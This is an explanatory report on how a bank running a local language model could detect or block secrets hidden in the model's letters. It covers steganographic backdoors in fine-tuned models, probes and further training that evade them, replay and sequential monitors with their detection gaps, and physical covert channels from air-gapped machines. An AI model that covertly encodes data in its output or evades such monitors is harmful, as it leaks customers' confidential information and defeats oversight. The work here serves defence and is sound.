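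The fully fine-tuned Ministral was also harder to judge in the main experiment. It lost more than 30 points on benchmarks, so a bank might reject it for poor performance. Adding ordinary instructions to the training repaired much of the damage to the other models' abilities but did not remove the trace. With that training, the bit probes were at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 cases.

### Five models and two probes

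In June 2026, Westphal and colleagues extended the test to five open-weight models, each with 8 billion or 14 billion parameters, from four developers. The secrets could now contain digits, punctuation and capital letters, which raised the number of possible secrets from 457,000 to about 81 million. The tampered models delivered the whole secret in 37.5% to 61.5% of answers, and their scores on six benchmarks fell by an average of 2.7%.

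The researchers tried to predict the secret without using the code, first with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, and then with a small neural network, which can also detect patterns that a weighted sum misses. To set the threshold, they repeated the test on each clean base model and chose a level that the model exceeded only 5% of the time. They flagged a model only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they tracked.

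| Tampered model | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Flagged | Flagged |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Flagged | Missed |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Flagged | Flagged |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Missed | Flagged |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Flagged | Flagged |

Each probe missed one model, but together they caught every model. A bank should therefore run both and investigate if either raises an alarm, which can at most double the false alarm rate.

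In the same study, five models evaded both probes after the researchers trained them further, but a specially built set of test prompts restored detection in all five. So a bank that finds nothing with ordinary prompts has not shown that its model is clean. Westphal and colleagues warn against treating probes as a complete defence and don't claim that their test set would work against other attacks.

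### What the defender must already have

Probing has a practical advantage over checking letters because the bank can do it before installing the model, using invented secrets, and without examples of hidden messages or the attacker's key. But it has several other requirements.

Inspecting the model requires a clean base model for comparison and software that gives access to the activations, which a chat window doesn't. If the uploader says which model they started from, the bank can download the original from its developer. If the tampering happened before the developer published the model, for example through poisoned training data, the original contains the same code and the comparison won't reveal it.

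The bank must also guess what kind of secret the attacker wants. Both studies used four-character secrets, and the researchers knew the format because they had planted the behaviour. A model that leaks account numbers might treat an invented password like any other word. If the leak needs a trigger, such as a customer's name, the test prompts would have to contain that too.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that both studies compare a tampered model with its base model, so the 5% false-positive rate applies to a model that nobody has fine-tuned. The bank usually needs to know whether a fine-tuned model has also been tampered with. A model innocently trained to quote reference numbers accurately, for instance, might also keep those numbers easy to read in its last layers. Westphal and colleagues recognise that false alarms about innocent fine-tuned models would be harmful, but their threshold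 doesn't measure how often these would occur.

There is still reason to expect probes to do better than word statistics, which failed to separate tampered models from honestly fine-tuned ones. Almost any fine-tuning changes how often a model uses certain words, but most of it doesn't train the model to keep a password in its activations while writing about something else. Running the probes on a few dozen ordinary fine-tuned models would show whether this is right.

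### Erasing the code with more training

A bank that can't tell whether its model has been tampered with could still try to clean it by training it further on harmless examples. Meier and colleagues did this with their fully fine-tuned TrojanStego models. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits had fallen from 96% to 65%, and the receiver never recovered a whole secret. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50% for both Llama and Ministral, the rate expected from random guessing.

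Even the 65% is of little use to an attacker, since informed guessing achieves 71% for lowercase letters. The cleaning also took far fewer examples than the attack, since 7,000 is less than 2% of the about 405,000 that the attackers used. Meier and colleagues give the smaller figure as 1,500 training steps instead of examples in their discussion of limitations, which may not be the same amount of training, but the effort is modest either way.

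A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model to match its house style may therefore remove such a code without knowing it was there. But if the tampered model wrote the training examples, they may contain the code, and the model may learn it again. The bank can avoid this by using letters that staff wrote before it had a model.

The result may not hold for every tampered model. Meier and colleagues cleaned only models they had fully fine-tuned themselves. The key-dependent code of Westphal and colleagues is easier for a model to learn and might also be harder to remove. Zhang's backdoor for running commands survived a clean second stage of training. Meier and colleagues expect that attackers could make such codes more persistent, though they cite research that describes this as difficult.

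The bank also can't easily confirm that cleaning has worked. The researchers could measure the fall in bit accuracy because they knew the code. A bank without the code could run the probes before and after cleaning, but no one has shown that their results return to normal when the code is gone. If the bank has suitable examples and the equipment to train on them, it would do better to fine-tune the developer's original model, which avoids the uploader's changes.

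### Signatures and scanners

A signature can show whether somebody has changed a file since its publisher released it. The publisher computes the file's hash, a checksum that changes if the file does, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Rinberg and colleagues recommend signing model files and checking the signatures before deployment. They also suggest keeping a tamper-evident record of every model version and having the server compare a file's hash with that record each time it loads the model.

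This check reliably catches someone who edits a developer's model and passes it off as the original, as long as it covers every file the model uses. The program that rejected the BadEngram model worked this way. The check works however well the attacker hid the change, and whether or not the change needs a trigger, because the bank only has to detect that a file differs from the original.

But a valid signature proves only who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the training data were clean, so a model that learned a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents would pass. A stranger can also produce a valid signature by signing a tampered model with their own key. Compressing a model or converting it to another format changes the hash, even when done honestly, so a bank that needs a smaller version should download the signed original and convert it itself.

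Scanning the weights for backdoors would help where signatures don't, because it doesn't require knowing what the file should contain. The probes scan for one kind of backdoor. Westphal and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by Anthropic researchers in 2024, in which simple probes could distinguish backdoored behaviour even when the model's text looked harmless. A probe for secrets from the prompt would probably miss a backdoor like BadEngram's, which made the model stop refusing requests and didn't encode a secret.

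A scanner that searches for a trigger won't find one in TrojanStego, which encodes secrets during ordinary use. Meier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing safety evaluations and model audits were not designed to detect this kind of leak. The June 2026 probe study is more relevant to a bank worried about its letters, but it covers short secrets that the researchers chose and placed in the prompts.

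### Running the same computation again

Replay checks the inference software. A bank can record the prompt, the answer, the settings and the seed, then use a second machine with clean software to compute which token should have come next at each step. This is possible because the seed determines every random draw.

One common method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. After "Thank you for your", in the earlier example, "letter" covers 0 to 0.4 and "message" covers 0.4 to 0.7. If the seed produces the random number 0.25, the software must write "letter". If the answer contains "message" instead, something interfered. An inspector who saw only the finished text could not have known this, because "message" is also a natural word there.

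Uncompromised software can also sometimes produce text that differs from the replay. Computers round numbers during long calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps, which can change with how busy the server is. If the random number is 0.3999, a tiny change in the probabilities can turn "letter" into "message". Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to OpenAI's hosted model 4o-mini and found that about 5% of the points in the text had more than one continuation. The figure was only 0.2% when they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine. Replay may therefore be more precise for a bank with its own server than for a large online service.

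The second machine reads the recorded answer in one pass and computes the probabilities at every position, which is several times faster than generating the answer again. This also prevents one harmless difference from changing the rest of the replay. Each token then gets a score for how easily rounding could explain it, and a second test checks whether the token was among the model's most probable candidates.

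Rinberg and colleagues designed this for companies that fear the theft of their models' weights through answers to customers. They tested it on four open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, a Qwen3 model, they calculated that less than 0.5% of the information could still leak undetected. Stealing the model would then take more than 200 times as long, which in their example means over 200 days instead of about one.

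The calculation assumes the worst case, so a real attacker would probably send less data than it allows. If replay accepts n tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂(n) bits there. That is zero bits when replay accepts only one token and one bit when it accepts two.

The remaining 0.5% is still serious for a bank with short secrets. Rinberg and colleagues put the maximum leak at about 16 bits per token for an attacker who can send any token. The remaining 0.5% is therefore 0.08 bits per token, or 32 bits in a 400-token letter, which is the size of one TrojanStego secret. An attacker who wants natural-looking text can't send 16 bits per token even without replay. Mistral's ordinary output has only 0.82 bits of entropy per token, so replay reduces that attacker's leak roughly tenfold, rather than the two-hundredfold that 0.5% suggests.

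The false-positive rate is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², which is 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is 0.01%. The rate applies to each token, so if errors were independent, a clean letter of 400 tokens would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm at the higher rate and a 4% chance at the lower. The graphs show the rate in per cent, so the lower figure is more likely to be the intended one.

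### What replay takes for granted

Replay can be trusted only if its records can. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the server logs every answer correctly and that nobody can alter the logs afterwards. They also assume that the checking machine is clean and that an attacker can't predict which answers it will check. For a bank, the logs would be a new collection of confidential prompts to protect.

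A large service can check only a sample of its answers. If 1% of them carry a message, it needs to check about 460 to have a 99% chance of including at least one that does. A bank that sends 1,000 letters a day could probably check them all, so it wouldn't have to worry about an attacker predicting which ones it will skip.

The seed must also come from somewhere the attacker can't influence. If tampered software hides 32 bits of data in the seed, a replay with the recorded seed produces the same letter and so doesn't reveal the leak. The bank can prevent this by having a separate trusted program choose the seeds.

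### Adding up evidence over many answers

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores of many tokens. This matters because a patient attacker can leave little evidence in any one answer, while a system that raises an alarm at every odd token will eventually flag an honest server. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) address this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published in October.

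Their method first measures how often clean answers contain a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain. Counting all mismatches would be useless, because between 41% and 87% of clean answers contained at least one, depending on the model. It then keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of the normal rate, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. The system sets λ using earlier answers only.

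If the normal rate is 10% and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. On a clean server the average multiplier is 1, because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The score starts at 1 and, like a gambler's money in a fair game, has at most a one-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200, where the system raises the alarm, however long it runs. The real version averages seven such scores for mismatches of different severity and allows another 0.5% for errors in measuring the normal rates, which limits the chance of any false alarm, over any length of time, to 1%.

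The researchers tested the method on four models against two attackers who had taken over the inference software. Only the stronger attacker knows the random numbers and can therefore make the changes look more like rounding. For each test, they built 1,000 series of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers.

| Model | Simpler attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: highest rate tested (bits per token) | Stronger attacker: series caught at that rate |
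|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The method detected the simpler attacker in every series and produced no false alarms. It missed the stronger attacker almost completely on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose clean answers already contained many large mismatches. At lower rates, it also missed some or all of the attacks on the other two models.

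Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that the remaining leakage rates could slow the theft of a model's weights but would not stop small secrets from leaving. The simpler attacker could send roughly 130 to 740 bits before the alarm, enough for several passwords, given the rates they report and answers of typical length. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stronger attacker could send a 32-bit secret in about 1,050 tokens, or three of the bank's letters, and the system would probably never detect it.

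The receiver in these tests gets the model's probabilities for the leading candidates as well as the text. Some hosted services supply these probabilities, but a printed letter doesn't include them, so a reader of the bank's letters would have a harder time. The researchers note that a slower code could work from the text alone.

They also compared their method with Rinberg and colleagues' rule, which raised an alarm in nearly every clean series and never caught the simpler attacker. The comparison is a little unfair because they chose to make the rule raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. A clean series contains at least 50,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about five false alarms. Still, the result shows why a bank needs some way to combine the scores for single tokens before using them.

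The 1% guarantee holds only while conditions stay the same. The bank must measure the normal rates with software it knows to be clean, or the system will treat the attack as normal. It may have to measure them again if staff start writing a different kind of letter or the bank changes its hardware or updates the software.

### Why replay misses altered weights

Replay tests whether the software followed the weights, so it can't detect a hidden code that is in the weights themselves. A model like TrojanStego gives "message" a high probability whenever that word encodes the next hidden bit, so a rerun with the same weights and seed produces "message" again. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case, saying that their scheme offers no defence if revealing the data is the model's intended behaviour.

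A rerun also repeats injected instructions, because the hostile email is part of the recorded prompt. It repeats hidden instructions from an altered chat template if the bank recorded the text after the template added them. If the bank instead recorded what the employee typed and reruns that with a clean template, the answers will differ.

Replaying the computation with a trusted copy of the weights would expose the alteration, because the copy would give "letter" and "message" their normal probabilities and the mismatches would accumulate. But a bank with such a copy can find the alteration sooner by comparing the two files' hashes. Replay then adds protection mainly against someone who changes the weights after that check, for instance in the running server's memory.

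If a stranger uploads a model as an improved version of a well-known original, no trusted copy of the new model exists. Replaying the bank's letters on the developer's original would produce mismatches throughout, whether or not the stranger's changes were malicious.

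## What an air gap removes and what it leaves

Westphal and colleagues imagine a financial institution that runs an open model on its own machines, "under the assumption that local inference eliminates network egress", or data leaving over a network. Running a model locally doesn't by itself prevent egress, because the machine may still be on an office network that leads to the internet. An air gap does, but the institution's data can still reach an outsider if staff post a letter that the machine wrote.

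An air gap greatly reduces how much data can leak. A day's 1,000 letters could hide at most about 50 kilobytes, which malware with an ordinary 100-megabit connection could send in four thousandths of a second. After installation, the attacker also can't log in to change the code or fetch the results, and any new instructions have to arrive in documents that staff bring in.

### Five ways to run a local model

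| Deployment | Closed | Still open | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine, answers read only on its screen | Network requests, and text that outsiders can read | Notes and decisions that people carry out | Let people take out only notes in their own words |
| Isolated machine, text published or emailed | Network requests from the machine | Data hidden in wording, layout or invisible characters | Show the model only what the recipient may know |
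| Isolated machine, code moved to connected machines | Network requests while the model writes | Requests the code makes when it runs | Review every package and outside address before the move |
| Local model in a connected desktop application | The model provider's access to prompts | Images, links and tools that contact the outside, and any text that staff send out | Stop the application from loading outside content |
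| Local agent with network tools | The model provider's access to prompts | All of these routes, plus anything the agent can send by itself | Let the network pass traffic only to a short list of destinations |

The bank example is the second deployment, and all six premises of a leak can hold there despite the air gap. Limiting what the model reads works against every code, known or unknown, because it leaves the model no secret to encode. If the bank drafts a letter to a customer using only that customer's file, the customer learns nothing new from an account number hidden in the letter. Some risk remains if the file contains internal notes about the customer, or if somebody else gets hold of the letter. In those cases, the next best measure is to have a model that sees only the draft rewrite it in full.

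Shankar's objection to code review was that developers may run code before anyone looks at it. With an air gap, they can't run it on a connected machine until someone carries it there, so the bank can review the code at that point.

A connected desktop application gives much less protection. Local hosting removes the model provider, but the flaw in Ollama's chat window shows that displaying an answer can still contact an outside server. Messages hidden in the wording of answers are a secondary concern here. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) applies similar reasoning to systems in which users decide who may read their files. A malicious program acting for a user can pass the files on openly, so the center saw no point in studying how it might do so covertly. Likewise, a bank should fix its chat window before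 it looks for hidden messages.

An agent with network tools is the most exposed, because sending data is part of its normal work. In PromptArmor's list of 20 vulnerabilities, the cases involving Zoom and one of Anthropic's products came partly or wholly from weak network controls around the agent's sandbox. In a case involving Atlassian, data got out despite organisation-wide controls on web search. These were commercial products, but a local agent can have the same weaknesses. The cases suggest that a firewall is safer than a setting inside the application, because it works whatever the agent does. The list of permitted destinations should be short, since an attacker may be able to collect data through a permitted one, as happened with Google Forms.

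According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommended in 2026 that organisations build controls into AI agents from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks. For the bank, a low-risk start would be an agent that can't open customer files.

### Answers that stay on an isolated screen

The hardest case for an attacker is a machine in a closed room where staff read the answers and nothing electronic leaves. Even there, staff leave the room remembering what they have read.

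A message hidden in an answer's wording rarely survives when a person writes down only the main points. TrojanStego's receiver needs the first 32 tokens of the answer in the right order. If an employee reads a 300-word assessment and writes down "Refuse loan, income not confirmed, call Thursday", the note contains almost none of the original wording, so the receiver can't decode the message.

Copying the opening sentences word for word by hand removes invisible characters but keeps the words, and therefore the message. Even if the employee replaces one token in 20, a message under the odd-even rule stays intact about 44% of the time (0.975³² ≈ 0.44), provided no tokens are added or dropped. The copy would still have to reach the attacker, which is unlikely for a private note and more likely if the employee types it into a public report.

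People mostly carry the meaning of an answer across the air gap, and a decision based on it can reveal information too. If staff always follow the model's advice on loans, each applicant learns one bit from the outcome. A tampered model could use that bit to leak part of a secret, but if the secret had nothing to do with the applicant's finances, about half of the decisions would be wrong. Lampson's remark that bad work leaves evidence applies here, because the bank would notice the unpaid loans.

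A person who wants to leak data is a much greater danger in such a room than the model is. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a review of attacks on isolated networks, cites Edward Snowden, who reportedly copied classified documents onto portable storage devices. Such a person doesn't need a hidden code. The National Computer Security Center's guide leaves out channels that only trusted administrators could use, because administrators usually have more effective ways to disclose secrets. Keeping phones and storage devices out of the room therefore protects the bank's data better than analysing the model's prose.

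### Sound, light and radio from isolated computers

Isolated computers can also send data through physical signals. Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has demonstrated many ways to do this. The attacker first gets malware onto the machine. The malware collects data and encodes it in a physical signal, such as sound, heat or the blinking of the hard drive's light. A nearby receiver picks up the signal and passes the data on.

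*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver. The computer's speaker plays one of two very high tones for each bit, and an infected watch on an employee's wrist records them. Guri reports speeds of up to 50 bits per second and distances of more than 6 metres, but with a laptop's speakers at 50 bits per second, an eighth of the bits were wrong at 6 metres and the signal failed completely at 8 metres. At 5 bits per second, there were no errors at any distance up to 9 metres. Nearly all the error rates in the tables are multiples of one in 24, so each test apparently sent only about 24 bits. A test of that size with no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

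*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes malware that sends data by switching the power management or device state of USB equipment on and off. An observer could read the bits from whether a phone was charging or from visible changes in a mouse. A radio receiver also picked up the signal, but only with its antenna touching the USB cable. The malware needs administrator rights. It works best when nobody is at the desk, because the computer may display notifications during transmission.

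Choi and colleagues also compare the speeds of earlier methods. The table combines some of their figures with Guri's smartwatch result and adds the time each method would need to send a 256-bit encryption key. The speeds come from tests under different conditions.

| Signal | Highest reported speed | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours |
| USB power control | 1 bit per second | 4 minutes |
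| Magnetic field of the processor | 5 bits per second | 51 seconds |
| High tones to a smartwatch | 50 bits per second | 5 seconds |
| High tones between loudspeakers | 166 bits per second | 1.5 seconds |
| Radio waves from USB data lines | 640 bits per second | 0.4 seconds |
| Current in the mains supply | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds |

Most of these methods would be fast enough to leak a password or a key, but all of them need malicious code on the isolated machine. A model that only writes text can't operate a loudspeaker or a USB port. The malicious code would have to come from a source such as an infected model file, tampered inference software or generated code that somebody runs on the machine.

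A bank can close the first of these routes by using a file format that holds only weights and can't contain a program. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cybersecurity, added a recommendation of this kind to its security manual in its *September 2025 changes*. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners note in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) that such formats rarely have significant drawbacks. For leaks through sound, Guri's most thorough remedy is to remove or disable speakers and microphones. A bank loses little by doing this on a machine that only writes letters.

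An eavesdropper can sometimes obtain information from a computer without malware. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) points out that every computing device's power draw and radiation vary in ways related to the data. An outsider with suitable equipment close to an untampered machine might therefore learn something from this side channel. The risk exists for any computer that handles secrets, with or without a language model.

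Most known attacks on isolated networks have used simpler means. Guri cites the security company ESET's count of more than 17 pieces of malware designed for such networks. Several crossed the gap on USB drives, including Stuxnet and Agent.btz, which infected a classified US military network. Another, USBCulprit, finds documents, encrypts them and hides them on a drive until somebody plugs it in elsewhere. If the bank's staff carry letters out on a USB drive, the rest of the drive could hold far more stolen data than the wording of the letters, so the bank should check the whole drive or send letters out on paper.

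### How much leakage the US Defense Department accepted

Long before language models existed, governments had to decide how much covert leakage to tolerate. The US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers in 1983 and adopted a slightly revised version as a standard in 1985. The criteria include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which covers programs that secretly pass data to each other on one computer.

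The department called any covert channel faster than 100 bits per second "high", because many terminals ran at about that speed and a computer that leaked data as fast as a terminal displayed it could hardly count as secure. It considered channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because closing them could slow the computer down for everyone. It also wanted administrators to be able to monitor any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. Anything slower fell under what the National Computer Security Center later called a "don't care" policy.

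The center itself doubted these figures. Its 1993 guide, one of *The Rainbow Books*, states that they don't follow from any specific policy. It gives the example of a 64-bit encryption key used for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak the key in less than 11 minutes, so the center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the leak would take more than eight hours.

The guide's opposite example is a collection of up to 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would take over three minutes to leak one image and more than an hour to leak 0.2% of the collection. The center considered this threat negligible, partly because someone would probably notice a channel that ran that long. The right limit depends on the size of the secret, how long it stays valuable and the chance of discovery.

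These standards understate the risk from the bank's letters. If each of 1,000 daily letters hid a 32-bit secret, the average rate would be 0.37 bits per second, which the department would have accepted in most settings as long as somebody could monitor it. If only one letter a day hid a secret, the rate would be about 0.0004 bits per second, well below even the strict limit for the encryption key, but the attacker would still receive a password every day. An account number may stay valid for years, so it could still be useful to the attacker after a slow leak. For short, lasting secrets, the bank should consider the total number of bits that could leak rather than the rate.

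The center warned that records from monitoring a covert channel generally can't show what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it. Copies of outgoing letters are still worth keeping, because a bank that later learns the code can search them to find out which customers to warn. The Bank of Korea plans to keep copies of the files its staff send outside.

The current US federal catalogue of security controls includes one for analysing covert channels and estimating their maximum speed. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, this control is not in the standard set for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organisation has to add it.

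### One-way links and review before release

Organisations with isolated networks often use a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. Its effect on leaks depends on the direction. If it points inward, documents and software updates can reach the isolated machine but nothing can come back through the link, which suits a model whose answers stay on the screen. If it points outward, letters can leave and intruders can't get in, but a message hidden in a letter leaves with it.

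Official guidance on AI in segregated industrial networks recommends pushing data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the industrial network. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre and their partners, covers networks that control machinery such as power stations. Where data must go on to a business network, it recommends one-way transfers and an audited holding area.

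This makes sense for a power station, where the main danger is that someone outside takes control of the machinery. The agencies also note that organisations typically use language models on the business side, on data that may have come from the industrial network. The bank, by contrast, keeps its model inside and sends the model's text out. Copying the industrial design would protect the model from intruders but would not stop data from leaving hidden in the bank's letters. The bank could still use the holding area to check or rewrite each letter before it leaves.

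Australia has detailed rules for that step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a trustworthy source to review, authorise and digitally sign all data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. The source can be a person or a system, but the chief information security officer must have approved it. When staff export data by hand, they check the signature and search all text for keywords. Anything that fails goes into quarantine. The organisation also logs every transfer and checks the full logs of these systems at least once a month.

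These rules would stop an employee from casually copying a customer file onto a USB drive, and the logs would help investigators afterwards. They are much weaker against data hidden in the wording. A keyword search can find the name of a secret project but not an account number encoded in repeated choices between "reply" and "respond", and a reviewer sees a normal letter. The signature also protects the hidden message, because changing any word afterwards invalidates it, so the bank has to do any rewriting before it signs.

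Advice specific to AI has a similar gap. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend monitoring a model's output for sensitive information and for unusual answers that might indicate a backdoor. This would catch a model that wrote an account number openly, but probably not one that encoded it well. They also recommend getting models from reputable providers and keeping a register of versions that the organisation has checked and approved, which is more useful here because it would keep out most files edited by strangers.

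### Compared with a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model already has the account number, so it doesn't need to hide it in a letter. The customer has to trust the provider to protect the data and not misuse it. CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially ones in environments that outsiders control, such as the public cloud. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest contracts that restrict training on the customer's data and let the customer audit the provider. A contract gives the customer a legal claim against a provider that breaks it, but it doesn't physically prevent a leak.

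In return, the customer gets a model from a known company with a reputation to lose. A stranger who uploads an edited copy to a model-sharing site can't easily get it into that company's service. The provider also has to guard against malware in model files, which helps a small firm without security staff.

A hosted model can still have a backdoor, for example from poisoned training data, and the customer has fewer ways to look for one. A bank with its own copy can check the publisher's signature, probe the model's internal activity and replay its answers. A customer who sees only text has to rely on the provider for these checks. Letters written by a hosted model also go to outsiders, so anyone who had tampered with the provider's model could read data from them in the same way.

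A bank can run a known supplier's model on its own machines. The Bank of Korea runs Naver's model on its own network, and any bank can download a model's original weights, signed by the developer. The bank's prompts then stay on its network and no unknown third party has edited the weights, but the bank has to secure the server itself.

A thief who breaks into a provider may find months of stored prompts in full, whereas a tampered local model leaks a few characters per letter. NCSC-NZ and its partners report several high-profile leaks through third-party services in 2025 alone, though not all of these were AI services. Hidden messages in a local model's letters are so far known only from laboratory experiments. For most confidential data, a developer's signed model on a well-run isolated server is therefore probably safer than a hosted one. A copy edited by a stranger is harder to rank,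 because nobody knows how many such copies contain a hidden code.
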